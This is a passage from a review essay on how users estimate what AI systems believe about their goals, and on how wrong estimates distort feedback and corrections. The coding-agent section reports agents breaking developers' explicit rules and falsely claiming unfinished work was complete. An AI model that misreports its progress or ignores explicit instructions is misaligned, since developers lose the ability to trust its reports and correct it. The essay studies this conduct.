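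The researchers also studied what people want from such replies. One group of crowdworkers imagined asking an AI system a question and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. Another group judged what the person asking wanted from other people. Some questions came from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and others were written to hint at a wish for validation.

| Share choosing reassurance or empathy over information | Forum questions | Questions hinting at validation |
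|---|---|---|
| Asking other people | 68% | 94% |
| Asking an AI system | 54% | 58% |

The models' average scores for validation-seeking were above 0.72, which fits a conversation between people better than one with an AI system. However, the two groups answered different questions, and imagining being the asker may have changed the answers. In a second task with more closely matched questions, people again expected more information and practical help from AI than from other people.

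These findings are about goals, but the participants never estimated what the models assumed their goals were. If users think a chatbot knows they want an honest opinion, they may take "you did nothing wrong" as its real assessment. A user who realised the answer was meant to comfort them could discount it or ask again more directly.

A chatbot could avoid such misunderstandings by checking what the user wants, but language models often answer immediately, according to *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026). *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that in real chat logs, people were three times more likely than models to clarify something and sixteen times more likely to make a follow-up request. Users therefore do most of the work of repairing misunderstandings, and they can only repair the ones they notice.

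Asking users more questions might not help them judge more accurately what a chatbot believes about their goals. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests, based on earlier research, that clarifying questions may make people feel understood whether or not the information they then receive is correct. A travel assistant that asked about dates and luggage could seem attentive while assuming that the traveller wanted the lowest fare.

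An early misunderstanding can also last. In simulations with 15 models, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance was 39% lower on average when a request was spread over several messages than when it came all at once. The models made assumptions early, relied on them too much and did not recover. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research by Tack and colleagues which found that performance could also fall when users changed their minds mid-conversation.

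*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users in the first of these studies were passive and didn't correct wrong assumptions. Real users might correct them, but only if they realised what the model had assumed. How much worse chatbots do in real conversations therefore depends partly on how accurately users infer those assumptions. The simulations also suggest why opening a new chat can help, since the user can make a complete request without the earlier assumptions carrying over.

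### When an agent works for longer

A misread goal can do more damage when an AI system works for a long time between messages. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, which edit files and run commands for software developers. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 27% of the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent had misread what the developer wanted.

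In 44% of those misreadings, the developer's request left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning a list split into pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. The agent's interpretation was reasonable, which makes this kind of error hard to foresee. A developer who had pictured only separate pages might not have thought to rule out scrolling.

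The most common problem (38% of episodes) was that the agent broke an explicit rule, such as an instruction not to ask for confirmation. The agent may have had the wrong belief about the developer's goals, or it may have represented them correctly and failed to act on them, like the models in Kwon's birdhouse tests. The logs record only behaviour, so neither the researchers nor the developers could tell which had happened.

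Developers also had to judge progress partly from the agents' own reports, and in 23% of episodes the agent misreported its work, for example by claiming that a feature was finished when it still failed. The overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. A false report that the work is done gives the developer poor grounds for thinking the agent understood the task.

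Agents rarely fixed problems unprompted. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, partly because people seldom report that a problem has gone away. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. A session was also more likely to have a problem if the previous session on the same project had one (52%, compared with 34% if it hadn't). Some projects may be harder than others, so this doesn't show that the agents kept the same wrong belief.

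Tang and colleagues compared agents built into code editors with agents that developers run from a command line, often for broader tasks. Command-line agents had fewer problems per message (0.051 versus 0.132), but any damage more often spread beyond the code being edited. It affected the wider project in 31% of cases (versus 13% for editor-based agents) and systems outside the project in 8% (versus 2%). The lower problem rate could mean that command-line agents made fewer mistakes or that developers checked them less closely.

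The study includes only problems that developers noticed and mentioned, so it can't show what share of misread goals went unnoticed or for how long. To find out, researchers could pause an agent partway through a task, ask the developer what the agent was trying to achieve, and compare the answer with the agent's plan.

### Whether a chatbot understands someone's values

Some people want a chatbot to understand what matters to them in life, which is broader than the goal of any one request. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people aged 20 to 29 chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, such as security, achievement and care for nature. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf.

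After seeing the results, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The model's answers agreed only moderately with their own, with a correlation across values of about 0.58. On the six-point scale, 30% of the scores matched exactly and 64% were within one point. If both sets were random, 17% would match and 44% would be within one point.

In a blind comparison, 15 participants thought the chart of their own answers represented them better than the model's chart did, and five preferred the model's. One of those five realised that she had misread some of the questions, so a person's own answers are also an imperfect measure of their values.

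The model sometimes erred by assuming that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read the model's explanation, he agreed that he didn't really think about the subject. Yun and colleagues think he trusted the automated explanation too much. Showing people the system's belief can change what they say about themselves, so researchers measuring the estimation gap should record users' goals before showing it to them.

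Another participant was surprised that the model inferred he cared little about nature, since he had talked about meditation, which he saw as closely connected to nature. He had assumed the model would make the same connection.

### Comparing users' estimates with a readout

No published study appears to have checked users' estimates of what a chatbot believes about their goals against a readout of that belief. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used the closest method, but it studied the chatbot's own character. In that study, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy.

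For each trait, the researchers found a direction, b, in the activations of the model, Llama-3.2-3B. They did this by subtracting its average activations when it showed the opposite trait from those when it showed the trait itself. They then measured how far the activations at the end of a participant's instructions, a, lay along that direction:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖.

After rescaling, participants' average predictions differed significantly from these scores for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. The researchers set the ends of their scale using instructions designed to produce each trait as strongly as possible, while participants decided for themselves what 10 out of 10 meant, so some of the differences could reflect how people used the scale. It would be more informative to test whether people who predicted more empathy had created more empathetic chatbots.

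The other studies each lack a different part of the comparison.

| Study | What people judged | Subject | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How memory works | Stored facts | A check against their own saved entries |
| Wang and colleagues | What a model could infer from a text | Personal attributes | Participants' own texts and goals |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Conclusions from their own chats | Mostly personal attributes, some goals | Predictions made beforehand |
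| Cheng and colleagues | What support people want | Goals | Users' estimates of the model's assumptions |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether an agent had gone wrong | Goals | A readout, and errors nobody mentioned |
| Yun and colleagues | Whether a model understood them | Values | Predictions of the model's answers |

The values study could test this with one more step. Before seeing the model's answers, participants could complete the questionnaire again as they expected the model to complete it for them. Researchers would then have the person's values, the model's belief about them and the person's estimate of that belief. Participants who repeated their own answers might achieve a correlation of about 0.58 with the model's, if the overall figure is typical of individuals. The items on which the person and the model disagreed, such as national security in the example above, would therefore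 be a better test.

To study how well users infer what a chatbot believes about the goal of a single request, researchers could use the assumption scores from Cheng and colleagues. Users would rate from 0 to 1 how much they thought the chatbot assumed they were seeking reassurance, once after sending a message and again after reading the reply. The first rating would show what they expected the chatbot to assume, and comparing it with the second would show whether the reply had changed their minds.

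## What a wrong estimate does to corrective feedback

People correct a system based on what they think it believes. If their estimate is wrong, they may ask for too small a change, correct the wrong thing or say nothing. The damage depends partly on whether they ask for a change or state their goal, and partly on how the system interprets silence.

### The travel user's correction

In a *relative correction*, the user asks for a change from the present state, as in "care more about time". The travel user wants a weight of 0.50 on time and thinks the assistant gives it 0.45, so they ask for 0.05 more. They also think its weight on cost is 0.05 too high, so they ask for 0.05 less. Suppose the assistant applies exactly these changes to its belief.

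| | Time | Cost | Comfort | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's goals (θ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| User's estimate (e) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Correction (θ − e) | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| System's belief before (m) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| System's belief after | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The user thinks the job is done. But the total variation distance between the assistant's belief and the user's goals has fallen only from 0.30 to 0.25, and the assistant would still choose the layover over the direct flight. The remaining error is

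m + (θ − e) − θ = m − e,

which is exactly the estimation gap. The user's goals cancel out, so knowing precisely what they want doesn't help them.

If the user sees another layover and repeats the request, the assistant will switch to the direct flight after the third correction, when its weight on time (0.35) exceeds its weight on cost (0.30). However, repeating the request cannot bring the distance below 0.10, because the assistant's weight on comfort is 0.10 too high and the user, who thinks that weight is correct, never asks for a change.

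A *full statement* gives the goal itself, such as "time 50%, cost 25%, comfort 15%, privacy 10%". If the assistant adopts those weights, its previous belief no longer matters, so a user's wrong estimate of that belief causes no error.

Real corrections are more complicated. A user who says "care more about time" hasn't specified how much more, so the assistant has to choose the size of the change. A learning system would also usually treat the request as evidence and make only part of the change. And it may not be able to change one weight without changing others. The version of the assistant that considers only time-first and cost-first travellers can't raise the weight on time by 0.05 without also lowering cost by about 0.03 and comfort by about 0.02, though in this case those changes would happen to help.

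Some relative corrections avoid the problem because the user and the assistant can both see the starting point. "Find me something faster than this flight" refers to a proposal on the screen, so its meaning doesn't depend on what the user thinks the assistant believes. A full statement of the goal helps only if the user makes one, and a user who thinks the assistant is only 0.05 off may not bother.

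### Feedback depends on what the learner has been doing

The example assumes that people give feedback relative to what they think the learner already does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They were told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and were shown examples. They then rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

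The dog did not actually learn. In the first two rounds, it behaved as badly or as well as participants had been told to expect. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. To people who had seen bad behaviour, the first step of that route looked like progress, and they gave it an average rating of +9.8. It didn't look like progress to those who had seen alright or good behaviour, and they punished it with average ratings of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively. Ratings varied widely within each group, and only the first group differed significantly from the others.

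MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action's advantage is its long-run value in a given situation minus the value of what the learner would typically do there, so the same action can have a positive advantage for a poor learner and a negative one for a good learner. The researchers built a learning algorithm on this idea and proved that it converges to behaviour that no small change would improve. The proof requires trainers to compare each action with the learner's actual tendencies, but they would have to "peer inside" the learner to know these. In practice, they estimate them from what the learner does.

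A wrong estimate can therefore reverse the meaning of feedback. Under the travel user's goals, the direct flight is worth 0.65 and the layover 0.50. Suppose the assistant normally books layovers, but the user thinks it normally books direct flights. The assistant then proposes a third flight, with one short stop, that is worth 0.60. The user sees a loss of 0.05 and marks the proposal down, even though it is an improvement of 0.10 over what the assistant normally books. If the assistant interprets the mark relative to its own habits, it will conclude that the user prefers long stops to short ones.

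People also change the kind of feedback they give as a learner improves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one teaching the other through messages. Teachers tended to start by describing what was desirable, then switch to evaluating the learner's actions as the learner's score rose. Evaluations appeared in 63% of games, descriptions in 34% and direct instructions in 6%. A description is closer to a full statement, while an evaluation such as "good job" makes sense only in relation to a particular action. These teachers could see the learner's score, but a user who can't might switch too soon.

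Other studies have found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. They may think the learner has improved, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may simply be tired. Earlier work summarised in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) found that people gave similar feedback whether they thought an agent could learn or thought they were judging a fixed performance. That work also found that mistakes by the learner could prompt more feedback. People's feedback may therefore depend more on what they have seen a learner do than on what they believe about its ability to learn.

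### Four distortions

A wrong estimate can make users correct too little, correct what is already right, correct the wrong thing, or stop at the wrong time.

Projection leads to corrections that are too small. Rearranging the earlier formula for a user's estimate, e = θ + w(m − θ), gives the correction that the user sends:

θ − e = w(θ − m).

The user asks for a share w of the change that the system needs. The travel user's w is about 0.18, so their correction removes less than a fifth of the error. A pure projector has a w of 0 and asks for no change, however wrong the system is. If the user made a new estimate after each correction, with the same w, four corrections would remove slightly more than half of the error. The travel user stops after one because they think it was enough.

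The formula also covers users who exaggerate the system's mistakes. If w is 1.5, a correction overshoots by half the original error. If w is above 2, the correction leaves the system further from the user's goals than before.

Users can also make a correct belief wrong. Suppose the assistant has learned the user's goals exactly, but the user thinks it still holds the old belief, m. The user asks for 0.30 more on time, 0.20 less on cost and 0.10 less on comfort. The assistant's weights become 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, so its distance from the user's goals goes from 0 to 0.30. It is now as wrong as it was at the start, but in the opposite direction. If the user had stated their goals in full instead, the weights would not have changed. People who kept teaching Habibian and colleagues' robot after it was ready mostly lost time rather than making the robot worse, because their answers described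 what they wanted, not how the robot should change.

A correction aimed at the wrong goal can do harm even when the system needs correcting. Suppose a user with the same goals thinks the assistant gives privacy no weight and has put that 0.10 on time instead. They ask it to move 0.10 from time to privacy. Privacy was already right at 0.10 and is now 0.20, while time falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The distance from the user's goals rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Teachers can make a similar mistake when they choose examples. In Aboody and colleagues' study, teachers' examples left learners free to believe that the spacing of the blocks mattered.

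Users decide when to stop giving feedback based on how much they think the system has learned, so even someone who gives perfect examples can stop at the wrong point. They may stop too early and leave errors in place, or continue for too long and waste effort. They may also give up on a correction that is working because they see no effect, as some people do with feed controls.

These distortions matter more for some learners than for others. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a robot signalled to its teachers what it had learned. The signals improved what the robot finally learned when it started with a biased belief, but not when it started without a bias or lacked a feature it needed for the task. Teachers' picture of the robot became more accurate in all three cases, so a smaller estimation gap doesn't always produce a better-taught system. An unbiased learner may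 do well with the examples a teacher would have chosen without the signals, and a learner that lacks the necessary feature can't learn the task from any examples.

### When the system reads silence as approval

A system that assumes users can see what it believes about their goals will expect them to object when that belief is wrong, so it will treat silence as a sign that the belief is right.

Suppose the assistant thinks it is equally likely that the user has the goal it has inferred and that they have some other goal. It assumes that users stay silent 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. When a user says nothing, it calculates

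P(right | silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

But users don't know what it believes, and those with the other goal actually stay silent half the time. The right figure is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64.

The error grows with each silence. If the assistant treats each silence as separate evidence, three in a row will raise its confidence to 99.9%. Even with the correct silence rate of 0.5, its confidence would reach 85%, which is also too high if the same users stay silent every time. Someone who mistakenly thinks the assistant understands them has no more reason to object the third time than the first, so the later silences add almost no evidence.

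A trainer's silence can mean disapproval. Loftin and colleagues studied 227 sessions in which people trained virtual agents with rewards and punishments. They classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the incorrect ones.

| Training strategy | Correct action | Incorrect action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 |
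| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

In the most common strategy, silence meant that the agent had done something wrong. Only six sessions fitted the assumption that silence meant it had done something right. These people were deliberately training an agent, so they may have praised it more freely than someone booking a flight would. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that trainers' experience with pets and the agent's responses can also affect how people train it.

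Loftin and colleagues model silence with three numbers. A trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider correct and μ₋ after one they consider incorrect, and misjudges an action with probability ε. Then

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

A reward-focused trainer might stay silent after 10% of correct actions (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of incorrect ones (μ₋ = 0.9). If the trainer makes no mistakes and an action is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, one silence lowers the probability that it was correct from 0.50 to 0.10. An agent that mistook the trainer for a punishment-focused one would raise it to 0.90. Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that can infer a trainer's strategy as they learn, and these needed less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

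In the model, trainers are as likely to mistake a correct action for an incorrect one as the reverse, which limits its use for studying the estimation gap. A user who projects will often mistake a wrong belief for a right one but seldom the reverse. A system that learned from such users would need a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

Telling people how their silence will be interpreted can backfire. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge moves in videos of Pac-Man. The participants stayed silent about 30% of the time. They first judged two videos without being told anything about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same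 videos. The researchers used the judgements to guide a learning program and measured its average score over 1,000 games.

| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence meant Pac-Man could do better | 459 | 410 |
| People told that silence meant no mistake | 447 | 371 |

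The judgements became less useful when people knew that silence would count as approval. The instructions also asked this group to praise a move only when sure it was the best one, so the program may have received less praise for moves that were good but not the best. Only 13 people received each version. The researchers ran the program 30 times on each person's judgements. These runs show precisely how useful those judgements were, but not how other people would have responded.

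A system could do better by estimating what the user thinks it believes. If the travel assistant knew that the user thought its weight on time was 0.45, it could interpret "0.05 more" as a goal of 0.50 and ignore its actual weight of 0.20. Cederborg and colleagues mention similar earlier work in which a learner took criticism to refer to the teacher's flawed picture of the world.

### An algorithm that tracks the person's estimate

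In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li and colleagues simulate a person who has to work out the robot's belief from its actions. Their starting point is the formula that Fisac and colleagues used for the person's choices, but they replace the robot's true belief with the person's estimate of it:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b_H(b_R), a_H, a_R; θ)).

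Here b_H(b_R) is that estimate, and the other terms are as before. The simulated person updates it with a particle filter of 100 candidate versions of the robot's belief. After each round, it does three things:

1. It updates every candidate as the robot would have updated its own belief after the last pair of actions.
2. It gives more weight to candidates that make the robot's latest action likely.
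3. It draws a new set of 100 in proportion to those weights, so that likely candidates multiply and unlikely ones disappear.

The travel example shows how much such a person could learn. The assistant prefers the direct flight once its probability of time-first rises above 0.6, so if it proposes a layover, the user can rule out anything higher. The user books the direct flight, and the assistant proposes a layover again. One booking would have raised any starting probability above 0.27 past the threshold, so the user can rule those out too. After a second booking, the assistant proposes the direct flight, which rules out starting probabilities below 0.09. The user now knows that the probability started between 0.09 and 0.27 (it was 0.20) and is now between 0.60 and 0.86 (it is 0.80). But they can draw these conclusions only if they know how the assistant learns from a booking.

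Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in a kitchen task, where the robot had to infer which dish the person was making, and in a grid where the person valued some locations and disliked others. The algorithm did better than three alternatives, including one that allowed for imperfect human choices but ignored the person's estimate of the robot's belief. In a further kitchen test, the robot began by treating every dish as equally likely, and the person began with a random estimate of the robot's belief.

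| Reliability of the person's choices (β) | When the estimate settled near the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 10 | About step 80 |
| 5 | About step 140 |
| 1 | About step 260 |
| 0.5 | Never within 500 steps |

People with a β of 0.5 acted so erratically that the robot learned little from them. It then made mistakes, so its actions were a poor guide to what it believed. With a β of 10, the person's estimate matched the robot's belief more closely than with a β of 5, but the robot learned the person's goal less well. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people choose fewer actions that reveal their goal. Someone who always takes the best next ingredient may take one that several dishes share, which doesn't help the robot tell those dishes apart, so the robot can still be wrong about the goal even when the person knows what it believes.

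All the people in these tests were simulated, and they knew the robot's learning rule. Real users are unlikely to go through 80 rounds of choosing ingredients before they understand what a robot believes. The robot still updates its belief as if the person's estimate of that belief were correct. Li and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the estimate and the belief eventually converge, but the assumption is least accurate at the start, when the person has the most to teach.

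### Whether the user needs to know the belief at all

Knowing what a system believes about their goals is not enough for users to teach it those goals, and may not be necessary. The simulated cook needed to know the robot's belief because the cook could communicate only through ingredients. A travel user who can type "I care most about speed, and I'll pay for it" doesn't need to know whether the assistant took them for a bargain hunter or a luxury traveller.

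Full statements also have limits. People leave things out, as developers often did in their requests to coding agents, and many couldn't put weights on their goals if asked. They are most likely to omit what they think the system already knows, so an estimation gap can make a full statement incomplete. If the travel user says only "time matters twice as much as cost" because comfort seems settled, the assistant may stay wrong about comfort.

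The value of a better estimate also depends on what feedback the user can give. Knowing the size of an error helps someone who can specify the size of the correction more than it helps players in the Scout Exploration Game, who could only accept or reject proposals.

The system's belief matters most when users teach by example, ask for relative changes, or decide whether to say anything. Even a user who has just stated their goal fully and correctly has to judge whether the system understood it.

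### Limits on teaching with imperfect knowledge

Researchers in *machine teaching*, which studies how to choose the best examples for a learner, have calculated how much a teacher's mistaken beliefs about the learner can impair teaching. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020), a teacher selects labelled examples for a learner that has a score for each hypothesis. Whenever a hypothesis mislabels an example, the learner multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. The teacher stops when it calculates that the learner's expected error is at most a target, ε.

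If the teacher misjudges only the learner's starting belief, the damage has a limit. Suppose each of its estimated starting probabilities is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true one. Devidze and colleagues proved that the learner's error is then at most

ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

Suppose a user thinks the travel assistant started at 0.7 on time-first and 0.3 on cost-first, when it actually started at 0.2 and 0.8. The user's estimates are 3.5 and 0.375 times the true figures, so the final error could be up to 3.5 / 0.375 ≈ 9.3 times the user's target. If the user wants the assistant to be 99% sure that they are time-first, each direct booking multiplies the odds of time-first by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After three bookings, the user calculates that the assistant is 99.3% sure and stops. The assistant is actually 94.1% sure and needs five bookings in total to reach 99%.

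A wrong estimate of the learning rate can do far more harm. Suppose another user knows that the assistant started at 0.2 and 0.8 but doesn't know that this version treats bookings as weak evidence. It assumes that a time-first traveller would make such a booking 55% of the time and a cost-first traveller 45%. The user assumes rates of 80% and 20%, so they make five bookings, which would be enough at those rates. The assistant ends up only 41% sure that they are time-first and still considers the wrong goal more likely. A user who made the opposite mistake, assuming the 55% and 45% rates when the assistant used 80% and 20%, would make 30 bookings when five would be enough.

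Devidze and colleagues proved that any misjudgement of the learning rate, however small, leaves the learner with an error of at least one-half on some tasks. This is a worst case, and the error may be much smaller on ordinary tasks. In simulations of teaching learners to tell moths from butterflies, teachers who overestimated the learning rate could leave large errors, while those who underestimated it could use far too many examples. The main cause seemed to be stopping at the wrong time rather than choosing bad examples. The researchers suggest that teachers measure the learner's progress to decide when to stop.

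Their teachers were programs and the intended learners were people, but the same mathematics applies when people teach programs. So a study could find that users know the system's current belief almost perfectly and still miss the error that matters most for teaching, which is misjudging how far each correction moves that belief. Researchers could test for this by asking users to estimate the belief before and after a correction, then comparing the change they expect with the actual change.

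A teacher who adapts to the learner can teach more efficiently, but can also be more vulnerable to a wrong estimate of what the learner believes. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) studies a teacher who chooses each example to suit the learner's current belief, and a learner who takes this into account. If the teacher knows the learner's starting belief, the learner eventually reaches the right hypothesis, usually faster than with examples chosen without regard to its belief.

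If the teacher starts with the wrong estimate and never checks it, the learner may fail however many examples it receives. Once the teacher thinks the learner is certain, it has no reason to favour one example over another and picks them at random. The learner still assumes that the examples were chosen to help, so it can drift into certainty about the wrong hypothesis. In simulations with three or four hypotheses, the failure rate rose roughly in proportion to the initial gap. From this, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the chance of success is greater than

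1 − ε / p,

where ε here is a limit on the distance between the teacher's estimate and the learner's real starting belief, and p is the starting probability that the teacher thinks the learner gives the right hypothesis. With a limit of 0.1 and a p of 0.5, failures would stay below 20%. They haven't proved this. They also found that differences in how teacher and learner interpret the examples could be almost harmless or very damaging, depending on the direction of the difference.

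More accurate estimates of a learner improve teaching in simulations. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023), artificial teachers watched a learner move around a simple grid and inferred what it wanted and how far it could see. They then chose a demonstration for a harder grid, weighing how much it would help against how long it took to show. Learners did better with these teachers than with ones that ignored differences between learners. The advantage grew as the teacher's estimate became more accurate, whether through a better starting guess or longer observation.

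### Beliefs about what a system can do

A person can know exactly what a system believes about their goals and still misjudge how well it can act on that belief. This matters for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and developers train it to produce more of what those people prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the system is.

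They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a clumsy one. In a simplified version, the safe option is worth 0, and the risky one leads to a further choice worth +10 if the system gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. If it gets it right with probability p, the risky option is worth

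10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Someone who thinks the system is perfect will value the risky option at +10 and prefer it. If the system gets the second choice right only 30% of the time, the risky option is really worth −4, and training on that person's preference will make the system worse.

Dandekar and colleagues express this as a formula for the probability that someone prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

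P(A preferred to B) = exp(αG_A) / (exp(αG_A) + exp(αG_B)).

G is the sum of each action's advantage, calculated as if the system will go on to behave the way the person imagines, and α sets how consistently the person chooses. Under simplifying assumptions, including error-free comparisons of single actions, a misjudgement provably lowers long-run reward by at most δ / (1 − γ), where δ is how far the person's valuation of an action is from the one that would produce the best training result, and γ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 10 points. The best beliefs for training needn't assume perfect behaviour, because a real system may never achieve it.

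They also trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid with cliffs. The agent made some of its moves at random, and simulated labellers stated preferences based on what share of moves they thought were random. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Share the labellers assumed | Actual share: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
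| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A more accurate belief about a system's abilities usually helped in this test, but not always. The correct assumption was best in three of the four columns, but when an agent made 10% of its moves at random, labellers did better by assuming it made none at random. When the actual share was 50%, assuming 10% was worse than assuming 0%, although it was closer to the truth.

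Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs by recruiting 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

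People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen safe driving (P = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after the researchers removed many for failing attention checks and a few at random to make the groups equal in size. It included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the result may not apply to less certain judgements. Seeing a crash could also make people more cautious in general, whatever they think of a particular car.

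The study concerns the car's capabilities rather than passengers' goals, so it doesn't measure an estimation gap. Participants could have known what the car believed about passengers' wishes and still preferred the slower clip because they doubted its steering. But the car could easily wrongly conclude from their choices that they valued caution over speed. It would then keep driving slowly after its steering had improved, and passengers who had only doubted its skill would not know why.

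## Showing users the system's belief and testing whether it helps

A system could try to close the estimation gap by telling users what it believes about their goals. Chatbots and other software can do this in several ways, and each should mainly reduce a different distortion of feedback.

| Method | What the travel user might see | Cost to the user | Distortion it should reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
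| Restating the goal before acting | "I'll look for the lowest fare, even with a layover. Is that right?" | Reading and confirming a sentence each time | Missing corrections, or ones that are too small |
| Clarifying question | "Would you pay more to arrive sooner?" | Thinking of an answer, and a delay | Corrections aimed at the wrong goal |
| Editable summary | "Prefers cheap flights", with a button to change it | Finding the page, reading it and keeping it up to date | Needless corrections of beliefs that are already right |
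| Live display read from internal activations | A bar for each goal that moves after every message | Dividing attention between the display and the task | Stopping too early or too late |

The travel user learns from a restatement that the assistant is looking for bargains, which someone who projects would not have guessed. But an ordinary sentence doesn't show how strongly the assistant favours cost, so the user could still ask for too small a change, such as "care a bit more about time". Editing a summary avoids this problem if the assistant actually uses the summary, because the edited version states the user's goals in full.

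Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of plain restatement or editable memory summaries. The evidence comes from studies of clarifying questions, a tool that checks replies against users' goals, and displays of the system's beliefs as read from its activations.

### What clarifying questions do to users

An assistant has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) compares clarification methods in a setting where users have limited patience. One method asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of the interruption.

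The travel assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that the user is time-first, and such a user would lose 0.15 by taking the layover instead of the direct flight. A question that settled whether the user is time-first would be worth 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. If the burden of answering is greater than that, the assistant should book the layover without asking. But this calculation relies on the assistant's own belief, so an assistant that was wrongly certain the user was a bargain hunter would never ask, while restating its belief to the user would expose the mistake.

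*Is That Clear?* tested how an assistant's questions affect what users do next. Half of the 180 participants used an assistant that answered immediately, and the other half used one that first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Every decision had three parts, each with a stated requirement and a preference that the participant had not yet expressed. The researchers prepared three responses in advance, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one.

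For example, a participant might need a lock installed within a week and tell the assistant they want to install it themselves. The faulty response would recommend a lock that they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
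| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses in which participants named the fault | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt better understood and were more satisfied, but did not report more trust in the assistant.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant that asked questions followed the answers, while the other chose at random between the options for each preference, so users of the second assistant had more reason to request changes. Random choices are a less convincing explanation for a difference within the group that answered questions. Those participants named 37% of the faults in parts of the decision that no question had covered, but only 23% in parts that a question had covered. They seem to have checked less carefully where they had just told the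 assistant what they wanted.

The experiment shows how a question could improve a system's belief about one goal while making users less likely to notice the system's other mistakes. It didn't measure the estimation gap, because nobody asked participants what they thought the assistant believed.

### A running check on goals

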